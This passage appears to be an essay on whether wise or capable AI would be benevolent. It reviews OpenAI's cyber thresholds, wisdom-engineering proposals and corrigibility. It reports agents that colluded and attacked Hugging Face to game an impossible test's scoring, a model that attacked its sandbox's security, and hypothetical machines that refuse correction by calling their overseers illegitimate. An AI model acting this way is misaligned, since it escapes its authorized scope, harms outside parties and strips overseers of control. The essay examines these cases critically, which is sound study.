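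A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws of every severity, in many well-protected real-world systems, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI also defines the lower "High" level by which attacks a model could carry out or meaningfully assist. None of these conditions mentions intelligence, wisdom or the model's goals, so a benevolent model and a malicious one with the same skills would be at the same level.

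This policy makes sense because a skilled model can be dangerous in two ways, and OpenAI requires safeguards against both. Malicious people might use it to attack others, which could happen even if the model had no goals of its own. The model might also take harmful actions that nobody had authorized. The company can test skill fairly directly by giving the model difficult tasks, but it is harder to test what the model would do when nothing suggests it is being watched.

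Goals and dispositions affect what happens after a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, including training the model to respect restrictions and monitoring it for unauthorized actions. In one evaluation, models faced extremely hard or impossible tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These are the company's own results under artificial conditions.

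Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and behaved better on this test, but OpenAI had specifically trained it to stay within its authorized scope. The result is therefore better evidence that developers can improve a model's behaviour and capability together than that greater capability by itself improves a model's goals.

Thresholds of this kind restrict a trustworthy model as much as an untrustworthy one. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. It accepts this interference because a mistake about the model's intentions could do much more damage.

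### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 had already shown that capable systems can cause a lot of trouble for the sake of something trivial. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents, not including Astra. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

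METR judged that the agents in this large attack were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

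A person would hardly think that cheating to pass a broken test was worth attacking another company. Yet the agents pursued this goal skillfully. They divided up the work, shared what they learned and together achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could understand that its makers never wanted it to dismantle the planet and still do it.

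The incident is some evidence for steps 4 and 6, because the agents gained unauthorized access while pursuing a goal nobody had intended. But it was far less serious than a permanent loss of human power. The attack lasted only a few days and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

It also doesn't show that the agents had stable final goals. They learned how the test was scored in order to pass it, but we don't know whether they wanted to pass for its own sake. Some of them took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. METR's conclusions are also uncertain. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

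A paperclip maximizer would want paperclips for as long as it existed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had only a short time to pursue anything, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have kept the same aim for a year or dropped it as soon as someone offered them a different task.

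## Can AI be made wise, and would a wise AI be safe?

If a machine can be extremely capable and still have a worthless goal, its makers might try to make it wise as well. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but they don't all mean the same thing by wisdom, and some of their proposals would be as useful to a paperclip maximizer as to any other agent.

### Managing one's own thinking

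In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI lacks wisdom mainly because it is poor at metacognition, or monitoring and managing its own thinking. The team includes Melanie Mitchell, who expects a machine's values to develop along with its intelligence, and Igor Grossmann, who studies how wisely people reason about conflicts.

They think that people need wisdom for problems that no calculation can solve. Sometimes the values at stake have no common scale, as when a family has to weigh an inheritance against getting on with each other. Sometimes the choice will change what the chooser wants, as having a child often does. And sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal procedures. But these methods often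 conflict, as the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do.

Metacognition helps a person choose between methods, find the information each one needs, and notice when a method has produced nonsense. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a leading cardiologist who recognizes that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether anything unusual about the case makes his expertise less relevant, and then adopts his view. Johnson and colleagues also list imagining several ways a situation might develop and balancing the interests of people who want different things as metacognitive skills.

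Language models already have some metacognition. They can sort mathematics problems by the procedure that would solve them, and on easier problems they can judge whether a step went in the right direction. But they often make up an answer instead of reporting that they don't have one. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding a checkpoint that interrupts a model whenever its confidence falls below a set level and makes it try again or look for outside confirmation. They also suggest that the model keep a reliability score for each source and lower the score if the source often leads to errors, and that a separate "auditor" criticize a draft answer before the user sees it. Some systems already do something similar. MIRROR, for example, has one component that produces an inner monologue and another that uses it to respond to the user.

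Most of these skills are useful for any goal. In another of the team's examples of wisdom, a political consultant named Ron imagines that his candidate has lost the election and asks what might have caused it. Ron could do this equally well for a good or bad candidate. A paperclip maximizer could likewise imagine that its factories had failed, admit that it didn't know how much iron was under Greenland, and defer to a geologist who did.

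Balancing people's interests comes closest to wisdom about goals. But a mediator needs much the same skill whether she does this because she cares about both sides or because they pay her to reach a settlement. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that wisdom is more than metacognition, since most psychological theories also include concern for others and for the common good. But when they propose ways to engineer wisdom, they write far more about metacognition than about that concern.

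### Checking the objective first

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) proposes adding a layer to AI systems that would question an objective before the rest of the system pursued it. He imagines telling a coding agent to clean up a software project's files. The agent deletes tests, removes inconvenient files, rewrites the documentation and reports success. The project looks tidier, but the programmers have lost tests they used to detect faults. Chang compares this to treating back pain with ever larger doses of painkillers while the injury gets worse.

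Under Chang's proposal, the system would have to settle three things before acting: how far into the future consequences count, whose interests count, and which losses nobody could undo. It could not silently ignore any of them. He writes the first step as

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

U is the original objective, expressed as a score for each outcome. H stands for the time horizon, R for the people whose interests count, and I for irreversible losses. The transformation T uses these to produce a revised objective, U′, which the system pursues. A second component checks for problems such as deception, the exclusion of people the action affects, and dangerous concentrations of power. If this check conflicts with the revised objective, a controller can pause the action, choose a reversible one, refer the question to people, or refuse. The last component lets people revise the rules.

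For the coding agent, the horizon might be the next five years, and the people who count might include programmers who haven't joined the project yet. Deleting the tests would then look much worse. If the team kept a backup, the loss would be reversible, but the agent would still have to consider how long the faults might go unnoticed. Chang wants to keep the results of these checks as six separate ratings, because a single total would let a system offset a bad result on one check with a good result on another. A plan with excellent long-term effects could then earn a high total even though it ignored everyone who lived near the factory.

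Chang supports the design with eight cases. Two are recent failures: social media that maximize attention, and language models that produce fluent reasoning without sound grounds. Four come from old stories. In one, Gilgamesh fails to become immortal and returns to the city whose walls will outlast him. Chang interprets this as replacing an impossible goal with a better one. The last two cases are a surgeon who has to cut a patient to heal him and a whistleblower who breaks her employer's rules to expose a fraud. They show why a ban on all harm, or a rule of always obeying authority, would be a poor substitute for wisdom.

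The cases explain why Chang included each part of the design, but they can't also show that it works. He acknowledges this, calling them qualitative stress tests rather than measurements. He gives no formula for T and reports no experiments. He admits that wisdom is harder to measure than intelligence, which has benchmarks.

Chang argues against the view that any sufficiently intelligent system would be wise. He reasons partly that if intelligence implied wisdom, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be false, and he takes the thesis to be true. Müller and Cannon would not accept this argument, since they dispute the thesis. Chang's observation that more capable language models still flatter users and invent facts supports his view better. It is evidence that greater capability hasn't reliably produced wisdom so far, though a defender of the broad definition could reply that these models aren't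 yet intelligent enough.

Such a layer could stop a paperclip maximizer if the planning part of the system has no goals of its own and pursues whatever objective the layer passes on. The layer could then replace "as many paperclips as possible" with "enough to fill this month's orders". But if the planner already has making paperclips as its final goal, the layer is just an obstacle, and a brilliant planner would look for a way round it. Chang doesn't claim that his layer would make a machine wise in the human sense. Much of the wisdom would still have to come from the people who decide how far ahead to look and whose interests to count.

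### Asking people which values are wiser

Developers could also ask the public what values to give a machine. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a way of combining people's answers into a "moral graph", a diagram that connects less wise values to wiser ones. The researchers collect short descriptions of values, called values cards. They use a language model to group values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other, and to write a story about a fictional person who moves from one to another. Participants read the story and the cards and say whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers connect the two values, but only for the kind of situation in the story.

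They count a new value as wiser if it clarifies what was really important in the old one or balances it with other important values. Suppose a man who wants his elderly father to stop driving cares at first only about his father's safety, but later wants to keep him safe in a way that preserves his independence. If most participants thought the man had become wiser, the graph would connect the first value to the second. A chatbot trained on the graph might ask how else the father could visit his friends before suggesting that the son hide the car keys.

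Of the participants, 70.3% agreed they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. These answers suggest that people liked the process, but not that the values they preferred were wiser. The stories may also have influenced them, because the researchers instructed the language model to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Telling the story in reverse to another group would be a good check. If that group also said the person had become wiser, the result would depend more on the storytelling than on the values.

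Majority votes on pairs of values could also fail to produce a wisest one. Suppose a third of voters rank honesty first, then kindness, then loyalty; another third rank kindness first, then loyalty, then honesty; and the rest rank loyalty first, then honesty, then kindness. Two thirds then prefer honesty to kindness, two thirds prefer kindness to loyalty, and two thirds prefer loyalty to honesty, so a machine following the graph would go round in a circle. This may seldom happen with real values, and limiting each comparison to one kind of situation may help.

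Even so, the moral graph addresses the quality of goals more directly than better metacognition would. It could give a machine a detailed record of which values people think are worth having. The machine could use that record to serve people or to manipulate them, so it would still need a reason to serve them.

### Does wisdom lead to benevolence?

According to LessWrong's *Benevolence*, Fox and Shulman's *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010) starts its argument from the reasons people have to be kind. We often expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live among people who reward cooperation and punish bad behaviour. These reasons depend on other people having roughly as much power as we do. A machine far more powerful than humans would have little to gain from our rewards or lose from our punishments.

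Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip maximizer makes 10 tonnes of paperclips a year while it cooperates with people, and could make 30 tonnes a year by seizing their factories. It values each year's output at 90% of the value of the same output a year earlier, so cooperating forever is worth 100 tonnes to it. If people can punish it by cutting its production to 2 tonnes a year from the second year on, seizing the factories is worth only 48 tonnes, so it cooperates. If they can't punish it, seizing the factories is worth 300 tonnes, so it seizes them. The machine is equally wise and has the same goal in both cases, so its good behavior here depends on whether people can punish it.

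Johnson and colleagues suggest that concern for the common good may often be the best policy even for a selfish person, because people deal with the same partners repeatedly and care about their reputations. This is plausible for a shopkeeper who depends on her neighbours, but it gives little reason to trust a machine that no longer depends on anyone. They also point out that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good, and hope that a wise AI would be too. But those people probably already had some sympathy for others. Better metacognition may have helped them act on it, and a mind with no sympathy would have nothing similar to act on.

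People sometimes begin by cooperating for their own advantage and come to value other people's welfare for its own sake. According to LessWrong's entry, which Fox helped to edit, this is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, for the same reason that Bostrom thinks agents will keep their goals. If an AI's goals did change, they might become less kind as easily as kinder.

Mark Waser, of the Digital Wisdom Institute, is more hopeful. In 2008 he argued that friendly AI was essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation, citing evolution, human history and the economic benefits of working together. This evidence concerns creatures that needed each other, so it doesn't answer Fox and Shulman's worry about a machine that doesn't need us. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser recommends that designers consider giving a machine moral emotions that it can't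 change in itself, any more than people can, and he warns that a self without a good blueprint might threaten humanity's existence. This advice would hardly be necessary if friendliness were inevitable, and it is close to that of Fox and Shulman, who also want designers to build benevolence in.

In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010; not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) responds to a talk by Fox. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to illustrate how little kindness the powerful may show to those who can't reward or punish them. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is becoming more influential. This is a good reply to the claim that the powerful are kind only when they benefit, since horses can't punish people who mistreat them. But campaigners succeed by appealing to people who already dislike seeing animals suffer, and a paperclip maximizer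 would have no such dislike to appeal to.

Cannon also wonders whether a machine that destroyed the conditions for achieving its own goal would be superintelligent. A machine whose goal is to win wars, for example, can't win any more wars once it has killed every possible enemy. Avoiding this mistake could protect people from machines whose goals depend on people, but a machine could keep making paperclips with no one left to use them. Cannon still agrees with Fox that nobody should assume a superintelligence will be benevolent.

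### Knowledge and disposition

Whether wisdom brings benevolence depends partly on what wisdom is. Some philosophers define it as knowledge of how to live well. By that definition, a machine that understood perfectly what makes a human life good would be wise even if it did not care whether anyone lived such a life. Dung's professor of ethics, who gives excellent moral advice but never feels inclined to follow it, would also be wise.

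If wisdom also requires the disposition to act on what one knows, as Aristotle thought practical wisdom did, then a wise machine would not knowingly devote itself to making worthless paperclips. The claim that a wise AI would pursue good goals is then nearly true by definition. Including good goals in the meaning of "wise" is more natural than including them in the meaning of "intelligent", but it doesn't help anyone build such a machine. Even if a machine discusses ethics brilliantly, its engineers still have to find out whether it will do what it recommends.

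A machine might also have the disposition to do good without the knowledge of what is good. It could be like an inquisitor who sincerely tortures people to save their souls, and who would do more harm if he were more sincere. So a machine would need both parts of wisdom to be trustworthy, and success with one is not much evidence of success with the other.

Even a machine with both might not be safe for humans. Cannon warns against confusing general benevolence with the survival of humanity. A machine that cared impartially about every creature that can suffer might, for example, end factory farming against our wishes. Some people would welcome that, but they would have to accept that the machine could overrule them on other things.

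### Learning to sound wise

Johnson and colleagues point out that when people score a model's outputs during training, they may like an output for the wrong reasons. A model trained this way might often copy a wise person's decisions without having the metacognition that produced them. For example, it could learn to include "I may be wrong" in its answers because raters like modesty, and do so as often when its confidence is high as when it is low.

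They suggest two ways to change the training. Developers could first train a model to recognize which situations call for, say, intellectual humility, and then train it to behave humbly in them. Or they could ask a model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both are right. These methods should catch a model that gives the right answer but states a bad reason for it. But the stated strategy is also an output, so a model could learn to state whichever strategy earns the reward and reach its answer another way.

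Evidence that models' explanations don't always match their reasoning makes this worry more serious. The preprint by Johnson and colleagues suggested that if people's metacognition is conscious, they can report it directly, so the ability to explain a decision comes "for free". The published version drops that phrase and adds that models seem to make up insights into their own reasoning instead of looking inward. It also says that training alone may not be enough, just as no amount of listening to people would teach a squirrel to talk, and that developers would then have to change how the models are built.

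Wisdom about goals is similarly hard to test, because there are no agreed answers about whether a goal is worth pursuing. Most existing tests of metacognition in AI instead check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If it says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. A model can't pass this kind of test just by sounding modest, because the tester has the correct answers.

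Johnson and colleagues propose testing wisdom more broadly, starting with the dilemmas psychologists use to study wise reasoning in people and having human raters or other models score the answers. The dilemmas would need new details, since the originals and discussions of them may be in a model's training data. The team also wants to include choices an AI might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Including these choices is better than asking only about quarrels between siblings, but a model can still describe the right choice and make a different one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

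The most useful evidence would come from what a system does when it has something to gain by acting badly. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace real-world experience, and conclude that people should introduce AI slowly. That would help people notice a clumsy or overconfident system, but would be less likely to expose one that behaved well only until it had enough power to behave badly.

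### Disagreement about what is wise

Anyone who tries to train a wise machine also has to use somebody's idea of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues ask whose goals and values an AI should adopt, since people disagree about questions like how to weigh happiness against liberty. They also doubt that today's values are the right ones, because values have changed a great deal even in recent history. A machine built to enforce the values of its time, whether in 1800 or today, might keep enforcing them after people had abandoned them.

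They propose giving AI the right strategies for reasoning instead of the right values. For instance, a machine might have a bias towards inaction and refrain from anything that risks harm according to any of several conflicting moral views. It would also need to learn what those views are and avoid being too sure of its own. Both people and machines could then keep adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the principles and judgements were consistent, with governments and other institutions helping to settle conflicts.

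This would leave more room for moral progress than a fixed list of values, but strategies are not neutral. A bias towards inaction favours people who are content with the status quo. If one group thinks a vaccination campaign is wrong and another thinks it would be wrong not to hold one, the machine has to decide whether leaving people unvaccinated counts as harm. Balancing interests has the same difficulty, since someone must first decide whether the interests of foreigners, future generations or chickens count.

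People who disagree about values can still agree that some goals are bad. Almost everyone in the vaccination dispute, for example, would reject the goal of turning the patients into paperclips. Disagreement about wisdom therefore makes it hard to decide how a very powerful machine should run the world, but less hard to rule out stupid goals. A developer who wanted only to avoid disaster could start with the judgements that nearly everyone shares.

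### Would a wise machine accept correction?

Makers who aren't sure they have built a wise machine will want to be able to correct it. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it allows this. Intellectual humility seems to help, because a machine that knows it could be wrong has a reason to let people check its plans. That reason gets weaker as the machine becomes more confident that it is right.

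Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine wants to do good and has a plan that would do 10 units of good if the machine is right and 500 units of harm if it is wrong. The machine can act alone or give people the chance to stop the plan. The people would stop every bad plan, but also one good plan in ten.

| The machine's confidence that its plan is good | Expected value of acting alone | Expected value of letting people decide |
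|---|---|---|
| 95% | −15.5 | 8.55 |
| 99.9% | 9.49 | 8.99 |

The machine should let people decide unless it is more than about 99.8% confident. If it is right only 95% of the time when it is 99.9% confident, it will act alone when it should not. Developers could try to make its confidence match its accuracy, but as it became wiser, it would justifiably consult people less often. This reasoning does not apply to a paperclip maximizer, which would consult people only if they knew something useful about making paperclips.

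Daphne's willingness to defer has the same limit. She accepts her colleague's view because he knows more about the patient than she does. A machine that knew more than we do about nearly everything would seldom have that reason to defer to us. It might still defer to us about what we want, because we would remain an important source of evidence about that, but it might not defer to us about whether we ought to want it.

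Chang tries to make his layer open to correction by letting people revise its rules, but he also thinks a wise system should refuse some revisions. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens, because he knew their song would make him want to steer towards them. When he begged to be untied, the crew was right to follow his earlier orders. Chang likewise wants some rules to be safe from a person or institution that has come under a bad influence. A similar lesson of his whistleblower case is that a wise system should ask whether its overseers are legitimate, not only whether they have formal authority.

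These are reasonable exceptions, but a machine that could decide for itself when they applied could use them to refuse any correction. It might treat its overseers' disagreement with it as evidence that they had been corrupted. Chang proposes that an authority is legitimate only if it has followed the proper procedure, is accountable in substance, and shows no signs of having been captured by wrongdoers. He admits that these conditions don't settle every case. Corrupt people could misapply them, and if the machine applies them instead, people are relying on the judgement that they wanted to be able to correct.

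AI developers therefore have to choose between two kinds of mistake. They can build a machine that always accepts correction, which can become a tool for whoever controls it, including a dictator. Or they can build one that accepts correction only when it agrees, which is safe only if the machine is wise. As long as nobody can reliably tell a wise machine from one that sounds wise, the first mistake seems easier to guard against, because people have long practised limiting each other's power.

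Judging whether an AI is wise could become harder as machines improve. Johnson and colleagues list as an open question how humans would know if an AI's wisdom exceeded their own. We know a chess program plays better than we do because it beats us. But if a machine gave moral advice that struck everyone as wrong, we could not tell from our disagreement alone whether it understood something we didn't or had made a mistake.

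### Wise advisers

A more modest aim is to build machines that help people make wise decisions but leave the decisions to them. In a point added after the preprint, Johnson and colleagues say they expect that, at least in the medium term, AI will "remain a collaborative tool" that supports human wisdom and does not act autonomously. That prediction already looks doubtful, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without anyone's approval. The aim is still sensible, because developers can decide how much to let a machine do.

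Advisers can be useful without being wise in every respect. Daphne might use a program that calculates a patient's risk and treat the result as one consideration among several. Johnson and colleagues also mention the technique of asking a language model whether it could be wrong, which leads it to output information about possible errors and biases that it had left out. A factory owner who planned to make as many paperclips as possible could use such an adviser to find out that her warehouse was too small, or that she was working eighty hours a week and had no time to spend the money she earned.

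The gap between knowledge and disposition is also less dangerous in an adviser, which can tell the factory owner what would be worth doing and leave the decision to her. If the advice is bad, she may notice before anyone acts on it. But she still needs the adviser to be honest. A paperclip maximizer that could only give advice could still pursue its goal by advising her well for years and then recommending a paperclip factory. A machine whose only goal was approval could do harm by telling her that a bad plan was brilliant.

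People who rely on a good AI adviser might also become less wise. Johnson and colleagues wonder whether people would leave it to machines to question their judgement, or whether machines would help people to question it better themselves. A doctor whose software always prompts her to consider what she might have missed could learn to do so without the prompt, or could stop doing so on her own. If she stops, she will also be worse at noticing the software's mistakes.

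An adviser can help only people who want to be wise. The gold-mine swindler could ask it whether a life of luxury is worth ruining pensioners for, hear that it isn't, and then ask how to forge a geologist's report. An adviser that knew what is good but had no disposition to act on it would tell him. It would refuse only if it cared about something besides answering his questions.
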